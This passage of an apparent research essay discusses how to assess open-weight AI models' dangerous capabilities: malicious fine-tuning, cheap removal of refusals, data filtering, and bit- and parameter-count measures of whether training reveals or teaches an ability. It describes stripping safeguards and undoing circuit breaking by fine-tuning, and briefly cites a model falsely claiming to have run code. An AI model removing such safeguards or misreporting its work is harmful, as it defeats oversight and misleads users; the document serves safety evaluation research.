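This gap is serious because the argument for release relies on the comparison with o3. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was from the High threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to it. If the margin was only a few points, underestimating reach by a few points could have changed the answer.

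### How estimates go wrong

Testers try only a few of the things an attacker might, so any measured score is, strictly speaking, a lower bound on reach. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint report from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, that tests which tamper with a model's weights give tighter upper bounds. That is true only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. OpenAI had some grounds for assuming this because it used its own most effective training methods.

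OpenAI was weaker on data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were also simple, and they say specialist security software and teams of cooperating agents could improve them. An attacker who is worse at machine learning but has better data might get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

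The baselines introduced an error in the other direction. OpenAI compared gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning with rival open-weight models that it had not retrained or given the same tools. It lacked the capacity to retrain every rival. The comparison makes the rivals look weaker than they are and exaggerates the counterfactual uplift from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues point out that this error was on the safe side for this decision, because a rival that scores higher even without retraining is more capable. A developer who compared its own model as released with retrained rivals would make the release look safer than it was.

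Testers who can reach a closed model only through its provider's service face a different problem, because some providers silently filter responses. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that the share of responses left empty ranged from 0 to 78.6% across twelve models. A tester who marks an empty response as wrong is measuring the filter rather than the model's ability. *FUSE* recommends reporting silent filtering separately from open refusals, and giving intervals so that readers don't make too much of small differences in rank. The same caution applies to OpenAI's results for gpt-oss, where some confidence intervals were several points wide, about as wide as gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests.

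Estimates of the budget needed also go out of date. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model used to take time and deep expertise, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). By May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered with one recent technique for doing this, up from about 600 in 2024. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are also lowering the skill needed to fine-tune biological models. Test results depend on the evaluation budget too. Zhang cites AISI work in which larger budgets revealed higher success rates on cyber tasks. What took a seven-figure budget and an expert team in August 2025 may take much less a year later, so an estimate of reach should state its date as well as its budget.

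When a model's weights are open, one attacker's spending can also raise everybody else's reach. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and stress that a group near the top of this range can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. This has the same effect as posting the dataset for model T, except that a hobbyist no longer has to do any fine-tuning and pays only to run the model, though the largest models need substantial computing power. This is still a good reason to follow their recommendation to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, even if the assessor is mainly worried about amateurs.

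### Open-weight models in 2026

Few developers of open-weight models test them in anything like this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for such models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

Models have become much more capable. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, set a new high for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. It did not gain full control of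 the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the American models did so in 20.

Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders, and its results are not directly comparable with the zero scores of gpt-oss and o3 a year earlier, which came from different networks. AISI had previously estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

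The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objection, so its safeguards didn't interfere. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 1,290 steps in cybersecurity tasks, found the same pattern in newer models. Five of seven closed models refused every request to build an exploit or demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable. Of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times, and GLM 5.3 never. Removing refusals from open-weight models like these would add almost nothing to their cybersecurity scores, but an assessor would still need to find out how much specialist training would add.

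Refusals still hide much of what models can do in biology, but they won't for long. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found several open-weight models quite comparable to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole path.

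Some developers now try to limit what an attacker could reach before they publish the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners tested it first, broader access followed, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and removed cyber-related data from the model's training. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

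Whether such a reduction lasts depends on how much of the ability fine-tuning can restore. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe a model trained on biological sequences that quickly and cheaply regained an ability its developers had tried to filter out. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering weakened the targeted ability in protein models and left others largely intact, but that the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Both studies used small specialised models, and filtering may hold up better or worse in a large language model. Moonshot's two scores compare the models before any attacker has retrained them, so they measure reach at a budget of zero.

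## Measuring whether training revealed or taught an ability

When a little fine-tuning restores an ability that a developer tried to filter out, either the filter left most of the ability in place or the fine-tuning taught it again. An assessor can't tell which from test scores. Researchers have proposed measuring how much information the model takes in during training, or how many of its parameters have to change. They have also proposed checking whether the original model could already produce the behaviour, if only rarely.

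### Counting the bits a model takes in

In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues defined excess description length (EDL), which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model absorbs from a training set. To calculate it, an assessor needs a model to train, a set of questions with correct answers, more questions of the same kind for a final test, and a record of the model's loss during training.

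The loss on a question measures how unexpected the correct answer was. If the model assigns that answer probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A loss of 2 bits corresponds to a probability of 25%, and a loss of 0.2 bits to about 87%.

The assessor records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, and adds up these losses. Training can continue with more passes through the same examples, but these add nothing to the sum. The assessor then finds the trained model's average loss on the test questions, multiplies it by the number of training examples, and subtracts the result:

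EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model learns from it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final test loss.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, and after each answer both of them train their copies on it. An answer to which the model gives a high probability takes few bits to send. The sum of the losses is the total length of Alice's messages, and the subtracted term is the number of bits needed to send the same number of answers with the fully trained model. The difference is the part of the messages that the model has learned and can use on new questions.

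Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.0 bits on a task and end with a loss of 0.2 after 1,000 examples. The quick model's loss drops to 0.3 after one example, then settles at 0.2. Its losses add up to 2.0 + 0.3 + 998 × 0.2 = 201.9 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 leaves about 2 bits. The slow model's loss falls evenly over the 1,000 examples, so it averages 1.1 and adds up to about 1,100 bits, which leaves about 900 after subtracting the same 200. The slow model took in more than 400 times as much information for the same improvement.

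The total can mislead if training stops early. After ten examples the slow model has taken in only about 0.1 bits, less than the quick one, because it has hardly learned anything yet. It is safer to repeat the training with sets of different sizes and see how the EDL per example changes:

| Training examples | Quick model: total bits | Quick model: bits per example | Slow model: total bits | Slow model: bits per example |
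|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.019 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.0019 | 900 | 0.9 |

The figure per example falls from the start for the quick model and rises at first for the slow one. Donoway and colleagues treat a fall from the start as the sign of elicitation and an early rise as the sign of teaching. The rise doesn't last, because once a model has learned the task, further examples add almost nothing. For a simplified task made up of separate facts, where each example shows one fact at random, they calculate that the figure peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of facts, or about 900 examples for 500 facts. An assessor whose smallest training set for that task had 5,000 examples would see only the decline and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

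### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies the measure to real models of several families and sizes, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best achievable performance.

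This result would be circular if the researchers called an ability latent only because it took few bits to bring out. They therefore ran controlled experiments in which they changed what a model had learned beforehand. In a preview of these experiments, Donoway and colleagues give the example of teaching a model multiplication in operator notation before fine-tuning it on the target task. This kind of earlier training cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and turned the early rise in bits per example into a decline. As a further check, the researchers shuffled the answers so that there was nothing general to learn, and EDL fell almost to zero.

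These experiments are good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge. They are less informative about borderline cases, because the experimenters knew exactly which skill they had added. An assessor testing someone else's model usually lacks that knowledge and has to judge from the number of bits alone whether the model already had part of the skill.

EDL also depends on how the assessor trains the model. With a lower learning rate, which makes each example change the model less, the quick model might need ten examples to improve as much as it previously did with one or two. If its loss fell evenly over those ten, EDL would be about 10 bits instead of 2. That is still far below 900, but a fivefold error could reverse a comparison between 20 bits and 60. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same training method when comparing models or tasks.

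Two further problems matter especially for dangerous abilities. First, a model may assign low probability to the form of an answer even when it has already learned the content. Refusal training makes the opening words of any real answer unlikely, so the first few losses will be high even if the model has already learned all the chemistry. Scoring only the words that carry the answer reduces this problem. Second, EDL averages over the whole test set. If one question in a hundred concerns the dangerous step, training that saves 5 bits on each such question adds only 0.05 bits per example. An assessor who used a general biology test could therefore miss a newly taught dangerous skill almost entirely.

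The method also requires correct answers to train on, so an assessor measuring a dangerous ability first has to assemble a dangerous dataset. It covers only supervised fine-tuning, although developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Counting the parameters that have to change

If a model already has an ability, a very small change to its weights may be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 conference NeurIPS, tests this by fixing nearly all of a model's parameters and training only a few, chosen at random. The researchers compare the result with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter:

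share of the gap recovered = (score with few parameters − original score) / (score with full fine-tuning − original score).

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

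The small number of trained parameters is strong evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a hundred can hold at most 200 bytes, about two lines of text. Their practical capacity is probably smaller. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would be 25 bytes for a hundred parameters, though a hundred scattered ones may not behave like a whole model. A skill such as reading comprehension could not fit in so little space, so the trained parameters must mostly be giving access to what the fixed ones contain.

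The argument gets weaker as the number of parameters rises. At 2 bits each, 10,000 parameters could store about 2,500 bytes, or roughly a page of plain text, which is enough for the missing step of a laboratory procedure. So the last part of an improvement may include something new even when the first half was clearly already in the model.

A recovered gap can also be misread. Suppose a model scores 40% before full fine-tuning and 60% after it, mostly because it has learned to put its answers in the form that the marking software expects. If training a hundred parameters raises the score to 50%, it has recovered half of a gap that is mostly due to formatting. If full fine-tuning barely helps because the training data are poor, recovering all of the small gap doesn't show what better data could teach. The researchers also choose the parameters at random, so their counts are upper bounds, and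 a better choice might need fewer. They describe their finding only as "a potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

The count also varies with the kind of training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 76% before training. With 13 trainable parameters, it reached 91% through reinforcement learning but only 83% through supervised fine-tuning. With 120, it reached 95% and 84%. They attribute the gap to the many details in a worked solution that are irrelevant to getting the right answer, which use up capacity in a model that imitates the solution. In their account, the scores used in reinforcement learning carry less information, but all of it concerns success.

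An assessor who used supervised fine-tuning would therefore need to train far more parameters, and might wrongly conclude that the ability was mostly absent. A good part of the 15-point gain may also reflect prompts and answer format, because Morris and colleagues quote a score of 88.2% from earlier work for the same model before training. They suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and only need to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers.

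Adding controls can make such counts more informative. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compare how readily a model learns several behaviours when they limit the number of parameters that training can change. Other researchers had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues attached a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model and trained a random 5% of them. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for false claims about code, and none of the effect for the other two behaviours. Only intermediate numbers of parameters distinguished the behaviours, because the model learned none of them with too few parameters and all of them with the full adapter.

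This study concerns what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives a wrong answer. Its design would still suit capability tests. A count of 500 parameters is hard to interpret alone, but it is more informative if the same model needs 50,000 for a comparable skill that it almost certainly lacks.

### What the original model can already produce

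Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use behaviour to distinguish revealing an ability from teaching it. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes these behaviours more likely and creation, their word for teaching, if it adds new behaviours to the set. The definition includes "practically" because a language model gives almost any string of text at least a tiny probability.

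An assessor chooses a base model and a number of attempts, samples that many answers, and checks whether any succeed. If the base model sometimes succeeds, later training may only have made a rare behaviour common. If it never succeeds, training may have taught the ability, or the assessor may have sampled too few answers to see a success.

Li and Liu use a formula to show how much reweighting alone can do. Reinforcement learning for language models often combines a reward for good answers with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The distribution of answers that strikes the best balance is

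q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here p₀(y|x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, R(x, y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers a and b, it follows that

ln[q(a)/q(b)] = ln[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

Suppose a is a correct answer with an original probability of 0.001 and b is a common wrong answer with a probability of 0.5. The wrong answer starts out 500 times as likely, so the correct one overtakes it when the reward gap divided by β exceeds ln 500, or about 6.2. If the correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, it does so when β is below about 0.16.

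The change can be abrupt. In this example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the correct answer's share from 13% to 96%. A standard test would show a useless model becoming an excellent one, even though 1,000 samples from the original model would have had a 63% chance of including the correct answer. If the original probability is exactly zero, however, the formula leaves it at zero whatever the reward.

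Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, which are easiest to see with a model that writes computer programs:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The model usually writes a correct sorting program already, and the training data contain plenty of examples. Training just makes it more reliable.
- **Tail reweighting.** The model writes a correct version of a harder program once in a thousand attempts. Automatic tests pick out the successes, and training makes them common.
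- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** The program needs a long series of steps, each of them unlikely, so complete successes practically never appear. Training helps only if something changes how the model produces its attempts, such as a search that saves promising partial programs.
- **Unsupported regimes.** The program has to use a company's private software library, which the model has never encountered. Neither imitation nor reward can help until somebody supplies new information, such as the library's manual.

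The first two regimes are elicitation, and the unsupported one clearly calls for teaching. Barrier-crossing discovery is harder to classify. Suppose a program takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten. Its chance of writing the whole program in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰, which puts the program far outside its accessible support. If a checker can recognise and save each correct step, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Li and Liu would count this as expanding what the model can reach. But measured in bits, the ability looks nearly latent, because a successful program with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ takes only about 66 bits to specify. Since the same ability can be classified differently under different approaches, an assessor who reports that it was "latent" has to state which measure they used.

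Accessible support also depends heavily on the assessor's choices. If a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.001, that answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts, so it would probably count as out of reach. In 5,000 attempts it would almost certainly appear. Li and Liu accept this, and say that their concept has no unique estimator and depends on the base model, the sampling method, the way of judging answers and the computing budget. The choice of base model matters a great deal after refusal training, because the model may then rarely give an answer that it gave readily before.

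### Is a latent ability just a cheap one?

All of these measures are matters of degree, and the result changes with the learning rate, the kind of training or the number of attempts. A supporter of the reach-only view can therefore argue that "latent" just means "easy to reach", and that assessors should report how much effort that takes. Donoway and colleagues make this argument easier by justifying the distinction partly on the grounds that actors with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power. If that is the reason to care about the distinction, a reach curve addresses the concern more directly.

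That a measure is graded is not a serious fault in itself. Capability thresholds also divide a continuous scale, and assessors use them anyway. Dependence on the training method is more troublesome, but a measure can avoid some of it by taking the best result over many methods. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, do this by defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with that model's help:

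C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T using the model's weights θ.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all of these can be measured in bits on one scale. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored below 30%, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The smallest model needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. After its developers had given it their ordinary further training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. That training included GSM8K problems, which may partly explain the change, but the result suggests that an ability that is hard to reach in one version of a model can be nearly latent in the next.

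Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't compute the true minimum, so their figures are upper bounds. They also find no principled length at which an adaptation stops being superficial, and they decline to choose one. The model that learned Galician from a forty-page primer would still fall somewhere in the middle, and someone would have to decide whether to classify its ability as revealed or taught.

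The better answer to the objection is that a trainer can spend a lot of money to give a model very little information. The essay *bits per sample* calculates the bits a model learns per unit of computing as the number of samples per unit of computing multiplied by the bits in each sample. Both factors can be small in reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt and receive a single pass-or-fail score, worth at most 1 bit.

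In an example with invented numbers, two groups want the same ability from the same model. The search group has no solutions to copy, so it uses reinforcement learning. It spends $50,000 on 5,000 attempts at $10 each, and the scores carry at most 5,000 bits. The download group finds a large file of worked solutions online and fine-tunes the model on it for $200, which gives the model 200,000 bits. The search group has spent 250 times as much money, but its model has received at most a fortieth of the information. The download group's route is easier when measured by cost, but the search group's route adds much less information, so by that measure it is much closer to bringing out something the model already had.

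So "latent" can't simply mean "cheap". But an assessor who only wants to know what a hobbyist with $1,000 can do today doesn't need to count bits, because it is enough to know that the ability takes $200 and a file. Bits start to matter when circumstances change. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the search group's cost falls to $5,000, and no one can prevent that by controlling access to data. If the file disappears before others have copied it, people who can't write the solutions themselves can no longer use the download route, even though computing costs the same as before.

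A supporter of the reach-only view can reply that a budget already lists data separately from money and computing power. An assessor who records both the cost and the data it assumes will notice that the download group depends on a file and the search group doesn't. This reply is fair, and it leaves much less to argue about. Calling an ability latent then means that one item in the budget, the information about the task that someone has to supply, is small, though the other items may still be large.

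A small amount of information is also easy to share, even if it was expensive to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A 500-byte prompt might take months of expensive experiments to produce, yet it would spread even more easily than the dataset for model T. The 13 trained parameters in the experiment by Morris and colleagues take up 26 bytes, which somebody could copy out by hand.

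## Forecasting what later methods will unlock

A test measures what people can get out of a model with today's methods, but those methods will improve while the model is still in use. Assessors allow for this with a safety margin, acting while the score is still somewhat below the danger threshold. The size of the margin depends on how long it has to last. A developer that keeps its weights private can test the model again in six months and tighten the safeguards if a new technique has raised the score. If the weights are published or stolen, the developer can't take them back, so the margin has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use the copies.

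### Why a latent ability might cause the bigger surprise

A latent ability needs only a method to bring it out, and someone may find one at any time. Chain-of-thought prompting, which means instructing a model to work through a problem step by step, is a good example. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that it raised scores on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. It worked on existing models without retraining. An instruction to think step by step contains no mathematics, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to solve the extra problems.

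If a model lacks an ability, somebody has to supply the missing information. Davidson and colleagues also describe Minerva, which Google made by training an existing model on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned in a way that kept the formulas. On hard mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter version beat a 540-billion-parameter model without this training. This gain was larger than the one from chain-of-thought prompting, but Google had to prepare the papers and use about 10% as much computing power as the original training, so nobody could have got the same result overnight by rewording a prompt.

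Distinguishing latent from taught abilities is useful in forecasts because two models that are equally useful to any given actor today may be far apart in two years. One may need a new elicitation technique to show an ability it already has, while the other needs a dataset to learn it.

### Letting the costs fall

A supporter of the reach-only view can reply that the assessor should forecast the costs themselves. If P is what the computing for some route to a dangerous score costs today, D is what the data cost, and the two fall by factors of g and h each year, then the cost after t years is

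C(t) = P/gᵗ + D/hᵗ.

As an invented example, suppose models A and B each need $100,000 of work to reach the dangerous score. Model A needs only computing, while model B needs $10,000 of computing and $90,000 of experts' time to write training data. Suppose also that computing becomes four times cheaper every year and the experts' fees stay the same.

| Years from now | Cost for model A | Cost for model B |
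|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $25,000 | $92,500 |
| 2 | $6,250 | $90,625 |
| 3 | $1,563 | $90,156 |

A hobbyist with $2,000 will be able to afford the route for model A in about 2.8 years (ln 50 / ln 4), but not the route for model B while its data still cost $90,000. The forecasts differ as we would expect from the argument from latency, but the assessor calculated them from two budget entries.

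The assessor can turn the forecast into a test. In three years, $2,000 will buy as much computing as $2,000 × 4³ = $128,000 buys now, so the assessor can spend $128,000 on computing today and see how far the model gets. Only the computing budget should grow. If the assessor allowed $128,000 for everything, model B would also reach the dangerous score, and the assessor would raise a false alarm about hobbyists.

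The yearly factor of four is made up, and good estimates are hard to find. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, model A would come within the hobbyist's reach in about a year and a half. But the estimate covers all models, so it includes the savings from switching to a newer one. Someone who keeps the old weights benefits from cheaper hardware and better training methods but not from the newer model's efficiency. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the cost of modifying one particular model falls.

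A smooth curve also leaves out sudden drops. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody finds a $500 technique for model A. The chance that this happens within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so an assessor who counted on having 2.8 years would be wrong almost half the time. The cost for model B can also drop, from $90,625 to $625 after two years, if somebody posts the data online as in the model T example.

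An assessor can include in the forecast both the risk that someone finds a cheap technique for eliciting a latent ability and the risk that someone publishes the data needed to teach a missing one, but can't tell how large either risk is from a cost curve measured today. Knowing whether the ability is latent or missing could help. If people find such techniques more often than they publish such data, a latent ability needs a wider margin than a missing one with the same curve.

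### What later work has added in the past

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much improvement a safety margin should allow for. It ran several versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small website. The version that had completed only the first stage of training succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time with the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

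On these numbers, a margin of 8 points might be enough for a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent, while a raw model would need 25 or more. METR gives reasons the figures could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low and the first gain too large. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and someone with the weights might have got much more out of the model.

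Davidson and colleagues looked at a wider range of techniques. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, similar to the range AISI cites. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. They also recommend a margin, which they call a "safety buffer". They took their numbers from other people's papers and don't put much confidence in any single one. Their list also mixes prompts that supply almost no information with large new datasets such as Minerva's, so it shows that later gains are common and need little compute, but not whether more of them come from latent abilities than from taught ones.

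Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled a related problem: predicting when larger models will start to do better than chance on a task that current models can't do at all. They fine-tuned weak models on the task and found that the improvement began earlier, in less capable models, and earlier still with more fine-tuning data. They described the shift with the formula

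E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where D here is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss in original training at which models begin to beat chance, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt then predicts when models will manage the task without fine-tuning.

Using only models with 3 billion parameters, Snell and colleagues closely predicted the point at which ability would start to appear on all four tasks they tried. They then held back their better models to test how early the method would work. On two tasks, it could predict that point about four times ahead in training compute, and on the others about twice ahead. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, that would be a year's notice at best. The method forecasts what new models will be able to do, rather than what new techniques will unlock in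 an old one, but it shows that a forecast can work without classifying an ability as latent or taught. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning surfaces abilities that the weak models already have or speeds up a change that more training would have brought about.

### Many attempts as a forecast

METR's measurements predate much of the progress in reasoning that developers have made through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new skills or makes it use its old ones more reliably. The dispute is useful to forecasters because it bears on whether a model's success over many attempts before the training predicts its score afterwards.

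Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to 25 very hard problems and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

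This suggests a simple rule for setting a margin. The assessor gives the untrained model 256 attempts at each task and assumes that later training could make it succeed reliably on every task it solves at least once. The rule would have been very cautious in these experiments, because the trained models' single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the untrained models' scores with 256 attempts.

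But the rule can also fail in the dangerous direction. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single steps of invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems of two to five steps. Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable after training, with an average success rate of 60%. They attribute this to small improvements in each step multiplying. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

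Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that training creates new capabilities. For a forecaster, their example shows mainly that 128 failures prove little, since a model with a 0.24% chance of success fails that many times in a row about 73% of the time. Testing each step separately would reveal the potential sooner than more attempts at the whole problem. In their data, the product of the steps' success rates correlates with success on the whole problem at 0.69 to 0.96. But these correlations compare steps and whole problems in the same model, so they don't show how well success on the steps before training predicts success on the whole problem after it.

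Distillation is another exception to the rule. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's worked solutions did better than the original, however many attempts each was given. An assessor who only samples from the original model therefore learns little about what abilities someone could add by training it on good outside data.

Later work mostly supports using success over many attempts as a rough guide to how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models at various points in their original training, and the models that did better over many attempts beforehand generally did better afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a high score on single attempts before reinforcement learning can mislead, and proposes success over many attempts as a better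 indicator. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from. Most of the gain came from finishing answers within the length limit and from getting them right more consistently. The trained models rarely solved problems that the originals had failed in all eight tries.

Theory also suggests a barrier, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final answers are scored, improving significantly on the original model may take exponentially many scored attempts in the worst case.

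The forecast is weaker for individual problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) looked at problems that a model solved at least once but no more than 25 times in 256 attempts. Separate training runs tended to fix the same problems. The results of models that others had already trained from the same starting model were a better predictor of which problems would be fixed than the starting model's own success rate. An assessor forecasting the effects of further training should therefore look first at the results of the most recent training, at least while the methods stay similar.

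None of this settles whether labeling abilities as latent or taught helps. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats success over many attempts as one measure of what a model can already produce, but that success is also a point on the reach curve, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

### When the model never learned the material

Data filtering allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers know what the model was and wasn't trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, they first removed biology documents that could bear on weapons, about 8% of the total under their stricter filter. They trained others on all the documents, then used a technique called circuit breaking to scramble how these models process such material.

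Both kinds of model did badly on questions about the removed topics. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text that contained nothing about dangerous biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand.

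Here the label predicts an important risk, that a hidden ability can come back by accident when somebody fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose. But a reach curve would have shown this risk too. The two kinds of model already differed after very little fine-tuning, so an assessor who measured even one point at that end of the curve would have seen which was more fragile.

Filtering limited the models much less when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use facts they lacked when given them. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right text with a search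 tool may not gain much from having the model read it.

These models are much like model B in cost. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the main obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. The research dataset they used, with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about $50 of computing, which it considers enough to reverse the filter if the data are available. A published dataset would therefore remove most of the total cost, whereas cheaper computing will hardly change it.

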